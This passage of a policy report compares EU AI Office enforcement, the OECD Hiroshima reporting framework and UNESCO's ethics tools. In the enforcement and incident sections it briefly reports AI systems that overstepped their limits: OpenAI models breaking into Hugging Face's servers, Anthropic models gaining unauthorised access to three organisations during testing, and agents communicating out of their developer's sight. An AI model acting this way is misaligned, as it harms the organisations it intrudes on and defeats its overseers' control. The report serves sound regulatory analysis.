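Anyone can complain through the Complaint Tool, but only about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the developer of its underlying model. Companies that build their products on someone else's model have a separate channel for complaints about the model. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they can allege a breach of Articles 53 to 55 but must give reasons and identify themselves. People who work with providers can report violations anonymously through the Whistleblower Tool.

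A small firm might use the second channel to complain if a developer refused to explain a model's limitations. It would probably hesitate, because its whole product may depend on that developer, which may guess who complained even though the Commission handles complaints confidentially. An anonymous employee has less to fear but may have only some of the relevant information.

Some people with useful evidence fit none of these channels. An academic who discovers that a model gives good advice on making pathogens does not work with the developer or build products on the model. Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's models broke into, could complain about those models as a downstream provider only if it had built an AI system on one of them. Both could still write to the AI Office, but without the formal standing of a downstream complainant, who can comment before the Commission closes a case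 that began with the complaint.

The office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. He supports its work on testing and evaluating models. The Commission lists him as a panel member, so he could vote on an alert to the office he advises. It would be sensible for him to abstain from such votes.

### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, 22 days after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* reported on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received them. AFP described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

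Not all of these companies got the same questions. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies got questions about copyright, while some developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety. Mätzler also reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions under Article 55. The figure of 30 therefore does not show how many companies had to explain how they manage dangerous capabilities.

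The safety questions covered three subjects:

- **Security.** The Commission asked how developers protect their models and infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI.
- **External evaluators.** It wanted to know how much access outside testers get and what companies do with their safety recommendations.
- **Monitoring.** It asked how companies keep track of what people do with a model after release.

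The Commission sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. It had contacted these companies informally first.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. The same day, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). She described the same three subjects as the August requests covered, so it is not clear whether the two companies received new requests.

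Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and to Anthropic models that gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. According to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

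A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw such escapes.

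The virus comparison explains why a developer ought to be responsible, but it doesn't show that the Act makes the developer responsible. The Act ties the duties to placing a model on the market, which is different from having an effect on the market. The Commission may not need the argument in OpenAI's case, since a released model was also involved in the breach.

As of early December 2026, the Commission had apparently not announced formal proceedings, a compulsory evaluation or a fine. Some press reports describe the two companies as under investigation, which is fair in the ordinary sense of the word. However, the Commission can use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 before it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine, and a request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

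### What the Omnibus changed

The powers over models came alongside new responsibilities for AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Its rules on the AI Office's competence have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The office now supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, in addition to products that a company builds on its own model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists several exceptions, including AI in products that EU safety law already covers, certain high-risk systems, and systems for law enforcement, border management, the courts and some financial institutions. The office also gained new powers to investigate the systems it supervises.

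This arrangement helps when a case involves both a model and a product. If a company's chatbot manipulates its users, one regulator can examine the model, the chatbot's instructions and the company's monitoring together. But the same staff may also have to deal with an unlabelled deepfake tool or a complaint about a customer-service bot, which could distract them from the most dangerous models. The amended law tries to prevent this by requiring the Commission to give the office adequate staff, money and equipment, according to the European Parliament, but the law doesn't specify amounts.

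### How many people does the AI Office have?

Published staff figures seem to conflict, partly because they count different groups.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 140, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit | The whole AI Office | Virkkunen's reply to a member of Parliament, June 2026 |
| 145, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance | The whole AI Office, in six teams | A Commission official, July 2026 |
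| 36 | The unit that evaluates the most advanced models | The Next Web, July 2026 |
| About 35 | People who work on enforcement | Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, July 2026 |
| At least 160 by 2030 | Recommended staff for supervising GPAI models | The think tank Pour Demain |

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports the July figures from the Commission official and Touzet. The figures of 36, 38 and "over 40" very probably describe the same safety unit and differ slightly because of vacancies, dates or how each source counts temporary staff. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Touzet's estimate could refer to that unit or to the regulation and compliance team, which is about the same size.

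It is fairer to compare Pour Demain's target with the safety and compliance teams, which together had 72 people in July, than with the office's total staff of 145, many of whom work on other things, such as promoting the use of AI. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to these two teams, the teams would have 110 people, still 50 short of the target. If only the safety unit counts, it would need about four times its current staff to meet the target.

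The AI Office can fill part of the gap with outside help. The European Commission has sought contractors for technical work on AI safety, including the evaluation of AI agents, and the scientific panel can supply experts for particular tasks. But the office's own staff still have to decide what to ask the contractors, judge their work and defend the result in court.

In May 2026, before enforcement began, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the AI Office's planned resources did not match its tasks.

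### Is dialogue first the right approach?

The Commission can demand source code and take a model off the market, but critics argue that a small team has to use these powers against some of the richest companies in the world, while the models keep changing. A major release came roughly every 110 days by the count cited earlier. By 2 December, 100 days had passed since the first requests, with no public outcome. A company could therefore replace a model before the regulator reached a conclusion about it.

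Touzet expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Before August, SaferAI and other groups signed an open letter urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". They also argued that the regime's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. The Commission also faces political pressure against enforcement. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies.

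The Commission also has good reasons to prefer dialogue. A technical meeting can correct a badly designed test in a week, while a fine can lead to years of litigation. The companies know far more about their models than the AI Office does, and engineers may explain a weakness more openly in a meeting than their lawyers would in a formal reply. The safety unit has 38 people, so time spent on procedure leaves them less time to examine models.

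Experience so far supports dialogue only when it is backed by a credible threat. Companies with the most to hide are the least likely to share information voluntarily. Larger companies withheld information while the office had no powers, and in the summer's most serious cases the documents they volunteered were not enough. Brando Benifei complained that Parliament had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog.

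Sending the requests in August was therefore the right decision, and it was made quickly. The Digital Services Act is an encouraging comparison. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's first duties taking effect. Although none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, platforms took their duties more seriously. But the team on those cases was larger and had years of experience with competition law.

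A sensible compromise would be for the AI Office to keep talking to companies but set deadlines. If a company has not answered a question about containment within, say, three weeks, the office would send a formal request, and if the answer did not resolve the question, it would ask for access to the model. As Touzet suggests, the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. It would then handle minor copyright paperwork more slowly, which is a real disadvantage for rightsholders but acceptable while staff are scarce.

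Two groups that advise the Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, want it to be better equipped. In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, published as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough for AI. They say the EU should enforce the AI Act effectively and avoid weakening existing law under external pressure. They would let low-risk uses develop faster but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

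The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI without relying on the companies that develop it or on other non-European actors. This is their most useful recommendation for the AI Office, because a right to a model's weights has little value without the people and computers to test them. They also recommend learning from near misses. Their advice does not bind the Commission. The abstract of their statement does not specify how many evaluators Europe needs.

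## How the OECD approaches the same risks

The OECD works through standards that governments agree on and questions that companies choose to answer. It cannot demand a company's source code or order a recall. Its standards and questions cover companies that only use AI as well as those that build it, and they extend to countries where EU law does not apply.

### The AI Principles

OECD governments adopted the AI Principles on 22 May 2019 and revised them in May 2024, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for companies that want to report to the OECD. The AI Principles consist of five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. They commit governments politically but do not bind companies.

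Two of the principles deal most directly with dangerous systems. Under the first, on robustness, security and safety, an AI system should work properly throughout its life without posing "unreasonable" safety or security risks, even under foreseeable misuse. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that behaves undesirably. Under the second, on accountability, everyone with an active part in a system's life is answerable for its proper functioning, according to their role. They should keep records of data, processes and decisions, and manage risks at every phase.

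If a recruitment tool discriminates, for example, the model's developer, the software firm and the employer each bear some responsibility. But no one has to define in advance what would make a risk "unreasonable". The EU's Code also leaves "acceptable" undefined, but it requires each signatory to set criteria that the AI Office can question.

### Due diligence

In late February 2026, the OECD published more practical advice, its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, to help companies apply the AI Principles and its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a general standard of responsible business conduct. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *OECD Publishes Responsible AI Due Diligence Guidance for Multinational Enterprise* lists three intended audiences for the guidance: companies that supply inputs for AI development, those that are involved in an AI system's life cycle, and those that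 use AI in their operations or products.

The guidance has six steps, which Governance & Accountability Institute's *Responsible AI Due Diligence* summarises for senior managers:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce that harm.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or help to provide one, where appropriate.

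Steps 2 to 4 resemble the Code's assessment cycle, but they start from harm to people and the environment, whatever the model's capabilities. They therefore cover bias in a cheap, two-year-old model as an ordinary case, although it fits poorly under the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. Step 6 also goes further than the Code, which mentions repairing harm mainly in connection with serious incidents.

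In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch says it is disappointed that the final text of the guidance does not identify the many human and environmental risks of AI. The network of civil society groups had lobbied for stronger wording for two years, and still considers the guidance useful. The omission matters because a company that has to compile its own list of risks can leave some out. Critics made the same complaint about the Code's third draft.

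The wider guidelines do have a complaints procedure. Governments that adhere to them run National Contact Points, where people can complain that a company has ignored the guidelines. These offices offer mediation and publish their conclusions, but they cannot impose fines.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The OECD's closest equivalent to the EU's reporting duties is a public questionnaire, launched in February 2025, which the OECD says takes three to four hours to complete. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, had asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies followed a voluntary code of conduct. The code lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI and came from a process the leaders started at their 2023 summit in Hiroshima.

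The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections. Sixteen of the questions concern risk identification and management.

The section on identification starts with how the organisation defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". It then covers how the organisation finds vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and how it tests whether a model or system is fit to move beyond development. Other questions are about incident reports from other organisations, risk metrics, outside experts, technical standards and cooperation with other sectors. The question on cooperation refers to "systemic risks" without defining them.

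The section on management includes questions on how test results lead to action and whether testing takes place in secure environments. Others cover data quality and bias, copyright, privacy, and what happens after release. The longest question, on security, covers access to unreleased model weights, how often the organisation reviews its security measures, and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. These topics overlap with much of Commitment 6 of the EU's Code.

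A company could answer all 16 questions without naming a model, a test score or a level of risk it would refuse to accept. Some questions are also hard to answer clearly. One covers the use of risk metrics, the accessibility of reporting channels, and rewards for people who disclose flaws, so a bare "yes" could refer to any of the three.

### What the first companies reported

Published counts of first-round reports differ because reports kept arriving. The OECD published 19 in spring 2025, and its September paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed 20. By the end of the year there were 25. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as a South Korean preparatory school.

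The OECD's analysis, summarised in *G7 AI transparency reporting*, found that organisations combined numerical measures with expert judgement. Many reported adversarial testing and using AI tools to evaluate models. Developers of very capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, as their safety frameworks also show. Larger technology firms focused more on "systemic" risks, here meaning risks to society as a whole, and had more advanced evaluation methods. Common safeguards included secure test environments, gradual release, data filtering and output moderation.

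Several participants found that preparing the report improved coordination between their technical, legal and executive teams. This may reveal gaps, such as tests that a lawyer has to describe but nobody has run. The company benefits even if nobody outside it reads the answers.

#### Nobody checks the substance

Before publishing a submission, the OECD checks only that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, according to the FAQ in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. It does not review or verify the content of the answers. The finding that many companies do adversarial testing therefore relies on the companies' own accounts. Companies have a reason to describe their testing favourably, and they do not have to include the results in their reports.

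The FAQ allows the OECD to remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. If a company reported that it always isolates dangerous models during tests, and one then escaped through a connection the company had left open, the OECD would have clear grounds to remove it. But the OECD can only request supporting information, so it would have trouble establishing the facts if the company refused to provide it.

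*The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an independent review of 24 submissions by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), found that even honest answers were hard to compare. The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and only one was mainly about specific models. Eight took the perspective of an AI developer and six that of a deployer, while the rest were mixed or took another approach. A reader could learn how a company is organised but would struggle to tell whether its newest model is more dangerous than a competitor's.

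About a third of the submissions relied heavily on links. Anthropic (2025), for example, answered the question on how it classifies risks by referring readers to its Transparency Hub. Linking saves work, and the company's page may well contain more detail than a form would. But the page can also change after publication, which makes it harder to establish later what the company reported.

Participants objected strongly to ranking the reports, arguing that rankings might penalize honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The concern is reasonable while nobody verifies the answers, because a company that admitted to a weak test could rank below one that hid the same weakness. But it is a poor argument against comparison in general, since comparability was one of the scheme's original aims.

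### The second round

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It combines tick-box answers with written explanations and asks model developers, application developers and deployers different questions. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations, including Amazon and Mistral AI, had pledged to take part.

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted between June and September. Four more had followed by the end of November, but Amazon and Mistral AI had not yet filed one. Both can still be included in the next full analysis if they submit reports by 15 January 2027.

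The new format has already produced clearer figures on AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and that 20 of those 26 have specific practices for identifying their risks. Only eight describe assessments that look beyond the model to its tools, data, memory, connections and surroundings, which are much the same factors that the EU's Code calls affordances. A micro-enterprise is among the organisations that check what their tools can do without human action, so this kind of assessment does not require a large safety team.

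The other 18 may also examine these factors without having mentioned it. Even so, the low figure is worrying after the Hugging Face breach.

### Thresholds without a number

The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes thresholds as predefined points at which developers must take additional measures. In its 2024 public consultation, the OECD asked, among other things, to what extent thresholds based on computing power are appropriate. The same question applies to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

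Researchers from the OECD, GovAI and the University of Oxford put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts between August and October 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the unsettled question of which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. A survey can show where experts agree, but it cannot show that a model just below a given threshold is safe. The OECD has not set a binding threshold of its own.

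There is also a case for relying less on thresholds. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* describes a guide by three researchers, supported by the Canadian AI institute Mila. Because the probability or severity of many AI risks is hard to estimate, the guide proposes that governments also make society less vulnerable and stop harm from spreading. For instance, a hospital that keeps offline backups is better protected against a cyberattack whether the annual chance of one is 1% or 10%.

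This is good advice for governments, and the EU's regime for models puts little of it into practice. But the advice cannot replace a developer's decision on whether to release a model, which requires some judgement about how much risk is too much.

### Incidents, hazards and disasters

The OECD distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which could cause it. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines both terms, and its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) adds draft definitions for the more serious cases.

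| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | The same, but with death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm of the last kind |
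| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope with its own resources |
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

The OECD's definition of a serious incident is close to the one in Article 3(49) of the AI Act and has the same problem with the word "irreversible". But the EU has no equivalent of the OECD's "disaster", so one death and an attack that overwhelms a region's hospitals are both serious incidents under the Act. The EU's term is wider in one respect, because it covers any infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, while the OECD's counts only serious violations of such obligations. If a chatbot illegally disclosed one customer's address and nothing worse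 followed, that could be a serious incident on a literal reading of the Act but only an ordinary incident for the OECD.

In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, such as the type of harm and the system involved, for describing an event. Authorities can use it to design their own forms, so that a regulator in Japan and one in France record similar events in similar terms. The framework does not oblige any company to report. The OECD also runs a public monitor of incidents and hazards, which draws on news coverage and so can miss events that never become public.

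### The Hugging Face breach under both definitions

The difference is clearest in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which involved one released model and one unreleased one. The OECD's definition includes "development", so it does not matter which model did what. To count as an AI incident, the breach must also have caused harm. Even modest damage to Hugging Face's property would be enough, though the incident would probably not be a serious one. The breach was arguably also a serious hazard, because agents that can break into a technology company could plausibly break into a hospital.

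Under EU law, the answer depends on the disputes described earlier over testing and what counts as serious. The OECD's definition therefore gives a quicker and more sensible answer, but only the EU's rules could require OpenAI to report what happened to a regulator within days.

The OECD's term "hazard" is also useful for the hijacked German wiki, which is a doubtful case under Article 3(49). If agents communicating out of their developer's sight could plausibly lead to harm, the episode was a hazard, and a regulator could record it as one without stretching the meaning of "serious".

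### The two approaches compared

| Concept | EU rules for GPAI models | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers that place models on the EU market | Developers, suppliers and users of AI, mostly by choice |
| Systemic risk | A legal term tied to the most advanced capabilities | No legal class of models |
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities | None that binds companies |
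| Part of the life cycle | Development to retirement, but mainly the model provider's part | Design to retirement, including the companies that use the system |
| Company reports | On each model, with test results, mostly confidential | Mostly on the whole organisation, published in full |
| Checks | The AI Office can demand documents and access to the model | Completeness and eligibility |
| Incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious ones | Shared definitions, no duty to report |
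| Consequences | Fines, restriction or recall | Possible removal from a list |

The OECD's approach is more open to the public than the EU's. Anyone can read a Hiroshima report, while the AI Office receives the full Model Report and the public gets a summary at most. Combining the EU's level of detail with the OECD's openness would be best, at least for information that would not help an attacker.

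Bogen and colleagues count 57 countries and one region in the group of governments that support the Hiroshima process. To file a report, however, an organisation must be based in a member country of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. China meets none of these conditions, so DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot file reports from there, which leaves a large gap in the process's reach. The AI Act applies to both companies if they place GPAI models on the EU market. Meta and xAI are eligible to report but do not appear on the OECD's list.

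#### Where EU texts follow the OECD

The EU drew on this international work when it wrote its own rules. According to Recital 12 of the AI Act, the definition of "AI system" should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations, and the resulting definition is very similar to the OECD's. Under Article 56, the AI Office must take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice. The dangers listed in Recital 110 closely follow those in the G7's Hiroshima code. The Commission also wants its incident guidance to align with the OECD's work.

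This common origin makes it easier for companies to reuse their work. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report that a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters covered by the EU regime, and that 58% of those are strongly or partly aligned with it. That is about 46% of all the questions (0.80 × 0.58), so the two overlap much more in subject than in what companies have to provide.

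A signatory to the EU's Code can therefore take much of its Hiroshima report from documents it has already prepared. Working from a Hiroshima report to meet the Code is much harder, because the company would still need test results for each model, risk tiers, safety margins and a reasoned decision to release. The OECD also warns that taking part in Hiroshima reporting does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

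## How UNESCO approaches risk and oversight

UNESCO works mostly with governments, whereas the OECD's questionnaire is for companies. It helps governments judge whether an AI system is worth buying and whether their laws and officials are ready for AI. Its main standard is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its General Conference adopted on 23 November 2021. All 193 member states, including China and the UK, supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*.

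UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is not binding, which may have made it easier to agree on. It invites states to apply it "on a voluntary basis", with new laws if necessary. It also offers guidance to everyone else involved with AI, from developers to end users.

### What the Recommendation asks for

The Recommendation is based on human rights and the equal dignity of every person. No person or community should suffer physical, economic, political or mental harm at any stage of an AI system's life. Any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

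The Recommendation covers an AI system's whole life, from research to dismantling. It would therefore cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face even if none of the models involved had been released, though OpenAI would have had no duty to report the breach.

**Proportionality.** Anyone who uses AI should be able to justify using it and their choice of method. The method should suit a legitimate aim, respect human rights, fit the context and have a rigorous scientific basis. For example, a council that can find most duplicate parking permits by checking for repeated number plates would struggle to justify using a large model to read every applicant's letters. UNESCO also opposes any use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

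The EU's rules for models have no similar test. A provider has to show that a model's systemic risks are acceptable, but not that anyone needs the model.

**Human oversight.** It should always be possible to hold a person or an existing legal entity responsible for an AI system. People may let a system make some decisions for efficiency, but they remain responsible. A human should make the final decision when the effects are hard to reverse or lives are at stake.

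The EU is concerned with control over a system, which is different from responsibility for it. For example, a hospital could make a doctor formally responsible for a triage system that works too fast for her to check, leaving her with little control over it.

UNESCO says governments should set up procedures for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, workers, the environment and society, with particular attention to people in vulnerable situations. It also says that if a system might endanger human rights, its developers should test it broadly before release. UNESCO calls for international standards with measurable, testable levels of safety. Neither the EU's Code nor the OECD has set such levels for the most advanced models.

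### The Ethical Impact Assessment

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) turns these principles into a long questionnaire. It is primarily for officials who buy AI systems, though developers can use it too. Suppose a public employment service wants to buy a careers chatbot built on a frontier model. Its team would go through five steps:

1. Describe the chatbot, its purpose and its users, including whether they can opt out or challenge its output.
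2. Explain why AI is better than other options, and check for prohibited uses, irreversible effects and threats to human rights.
3. Decide who is responsible for what, and consider which perspectives the team lacks.
4. Plan how to consult the people the chatbot will affect, especially those with the least influence over it.
5. Check the chatbot against UNESCO's principles, which the questionnaire groups under seven headings: safety and security; fairness; sustainability; privacy; human oversight; transparency and accountability; and public awareness.

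Under each heading in step 5, the team first answers questions about its safeguards and then lists possible benefits and harms. It rates each harm by its severity and likelihood, who would suffer it and for how long, and how easily it could be remedied.

If the chatbot might steer women towards lower-paid jobs, for instance, the team could rate the gravity as "serious" and the likelihood as "high". It would probably rate the chance of repairing the harm as "low", since UNESCO gives economic loss as an example of that level. The team then explains how much its safeguards help, what else it will do, and which extreme cases would make it stop the chatbot immediately.

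The ratings are rough. "High" likelihood means only that the harm is "probable", and UNESCO acknowledges that severity depends on the situation and the team's judgement. The assessment has no overall score or pass mark, so the service could record a serious and likely harm and still buy the chatbot. Unlike a signatory to the Code, the service would not have to set criteria for accepting risks. UNESCO relies more on publicity and encourages governments to publish their completed assessments.

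Teams using the method also consider harms that build up over time, such as a gradual increase in prejudice. This makes the method better suited than Article 3(65) to addressing slow harm to public debate.

#### Systems built on a general-purpose model

In the first step, the team states whether the system uses a purpose-built model or an off-the-shelf one. UNESCO's examples of off-the-shelf models include ChatGPT. The team then lists the outside models, software and data the system depends on, along with the risks they bring. For example, a pre-trained model might reproduce biases from its training data that the project cannot control.

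Several later questions are also about the model:

- What testing led the team or its supplier to choose this model?
- What protects the system from manipulation, such as hidden instructions in a document it reads?
- Are the training datasets known and traceable?
- Can public authorities request a copy of the code?
- Could the system make decisions that the people in charge lack the expertise to correct or override?

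The employment service could answer few of these itself. UNESCO suggests sending such questions to bidders and using their answers to help choose a supplier. But a bidder that rents its model from a frontier developer may not know the answers either.

The information developers must provide under Article 53 of the AI Act helps with this problem, but a summary of the training content doesn't make every dataset traceable. An honest bidder might therefore have to leave some answers incomplete, and the service would have to decide whether those answers were good enough.

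### The Readiness Assessment Methodology

The questionnaire is of little use if nobody in a government can judge the answers, so UNESCO's other main tool, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, is used to assess countries rather than models. According to UNESCO, member states asked for this methodology because they were at different stages of AI development. UNESCO launched both tools in Prague on 13 December 2022.

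The methodology covers whether a country's laws and policies are adequate and whether its officials and institutions have the necessary technical skills, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. The figure in that title is the number of countries UNESCO planned to support, not the number that have completed an assessment. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* describes how UNESCO's staff and expert advisers turned the Recommendation's themes into more concrete indicators, and how UNESCO and each country divide the work.

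If an assessment found that a country had a strong data protection law but only two officials who could test software for bias, the country might do better to train more officials than to pass another law. The assessment would not show whether any particular model was dangerous, and a model developed abroad could harm even a well-prepared country.

Rich countries need to examine their readiness too, as the AI Office's shortage of staff shows.

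### Training the supervisors

UNESCO has also helped European authorities prepare for the AI Act. On 5 October 2023, it launched a project with the European Commission and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) (RDI, *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands*, 2023). The Commission paid for it. The project was meant to review how countries supervise AI and to offer good practices, practice scenarios and direct help to the Dutch authority (European Commission, 2023).

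The European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities* reports that more than 700 civil servants from over 15 EU countries attended the project's training in person between December 2023 and December 2025. The project also produced a training toolkit, a map of the steps for complying with the AI Act, a board game and three case studies. The case studies cover an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits, a chatbot for public services and the labelling of AI-generated content.

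Of the participants who gave feedback, 97% said the training met their needs. This feedback does not show whether they became better at finding a biased algorithm or an unsafe chatbot. The training was mainly for national authorities, which do not enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. It could still help if an authority recognised a problem in a product and alerted the Commission to the underlying model.

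#### Can AI be supervised like aviation?

Supervisors and researchers met at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris on 28 May 2025, according to the agenda for UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025). Several of them contributed to UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), published that November.

One contributor, Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, argues that regulators cannot simply copy aviation or nuclear safety. He writes that engineers can specify an aircraft's parts and trace the cause of a failure, whereas an AI system's behaviour emerges from training and changes with its context. He therefore proposes specialist observation units, libraries of past failures and corrections, and continuous monitoring instead of occasional audits.

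Continuous monitoring would suit models that companies replace every few months, but it needs access and staff that most authorities lack. Zandermann allows for this by letting new authorities start with a person in charge of oversight and a collection of cases. His contrast with aviation has limits, because independent accident investigation, which Küsters recommends for AI, does not require anyone to predict a system's behaviour in advance.

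#### The network of authorities

The European project contributed to the creation of the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities (GNAIS). UNESCO launched it at a forum in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025, along with a separate network for civil society and academia, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*. Luxembourg's data protection authority attended a closed session on the first day, where members discussed priorities (CNPD, 2025).

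Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority has joined UNESCO's Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities (Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities*). Gabonese authorities attended an information session in Libreville on 31 March 2026, as part of an effort to recruit members in every region (SUFE's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026)).

The network could save a small authority from having to discover every problem itself. If one member found that a popular chatbot gave women worse advice, others could repeat the test in their own languages. But the network gives its members no new powers over the chatbot's developer.

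### Red teaming for non-specialists

UNESCO's *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2025) is a guide to red teaming, a test in which participants try to make a generative AI model produce stereotypes or harmful content, particularly content that enables online violence against women. UNESCO wrote it with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI, and based it on an exercise at UNESCO. The guide is for policymakers, teachers and community groups, according to Global Teacher Prize's *New UNESCO Playbook Helps Communities Red Team AI for Social Good*.

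The red teaming in the EU's Code is more technical than UNESCO's and needs expert testers. Teachers using the public version of a model would not be able to establish whether it can help design a pathogen, but they might be better than the developer's engineers at noticing if it gives girls and boys different career advice.

If volunteers got 15 sexist answers from 400 prompts written to provoke sexism, the 3.75% failure rate would not apply to ordinary conversations. The exercise would show that the problem exists, and a more systematic test could then measure how common it is. In UNESCO's podcast episode *Red teaming as a supervisory tool*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence discusses methods that authorities can use even with limited resources.

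### Gender bias in a popular chatbot

Suppose a chatbot with 20 million users in the EU gives advice on what salary to ask for. Researchers send it 1,000 pairs of questions that are identical except for the applicant's gender. The recommended salary averages €48,000 for men and €45,000 for women, which is 6.25% less.

| Question | UNESCO | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the assessment start? | With the women who get worse advice | With the capabilities of the underlying model |
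| Does the bias count? | Yes, whatever model the chatbot uses | Only if the provider finds that it is a systemic risk |
| Who should act? | Governments, developers and organisations that use the chatbot | The model's provider |
| What if they do nothing? | No penalty under the Recommendation | Possible fines or restrictions if the provider has broken its duties |

Under the Recommendation, governments should require those responsible for the chatbot to disclose and combat the stereotyping, and its victims should have an effective remedy. If the employment service wanted to buy the chatbot, it would ask whether the supplier had tested it with different groups and combinations of characteristics, because a test of women in general could miss worse advice for older women with disabilities. UNESCO gives no figure for an acceptable gap between groups, so the service would have to decide whether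 even 1% was too much.

Under the EU's rules, Article 55 applies only if the underlying model is one with systemic risk, however many people use the chatbot. If it is, a provider that has signed the Code must consider discrimination but can conclude that this bias is not systemic. On the reading that requires the risk to be significantly higher in frontier models, that conclusion would be reasonable if older models had a gap of 6%, but much harder to defend if their gap were 1%.

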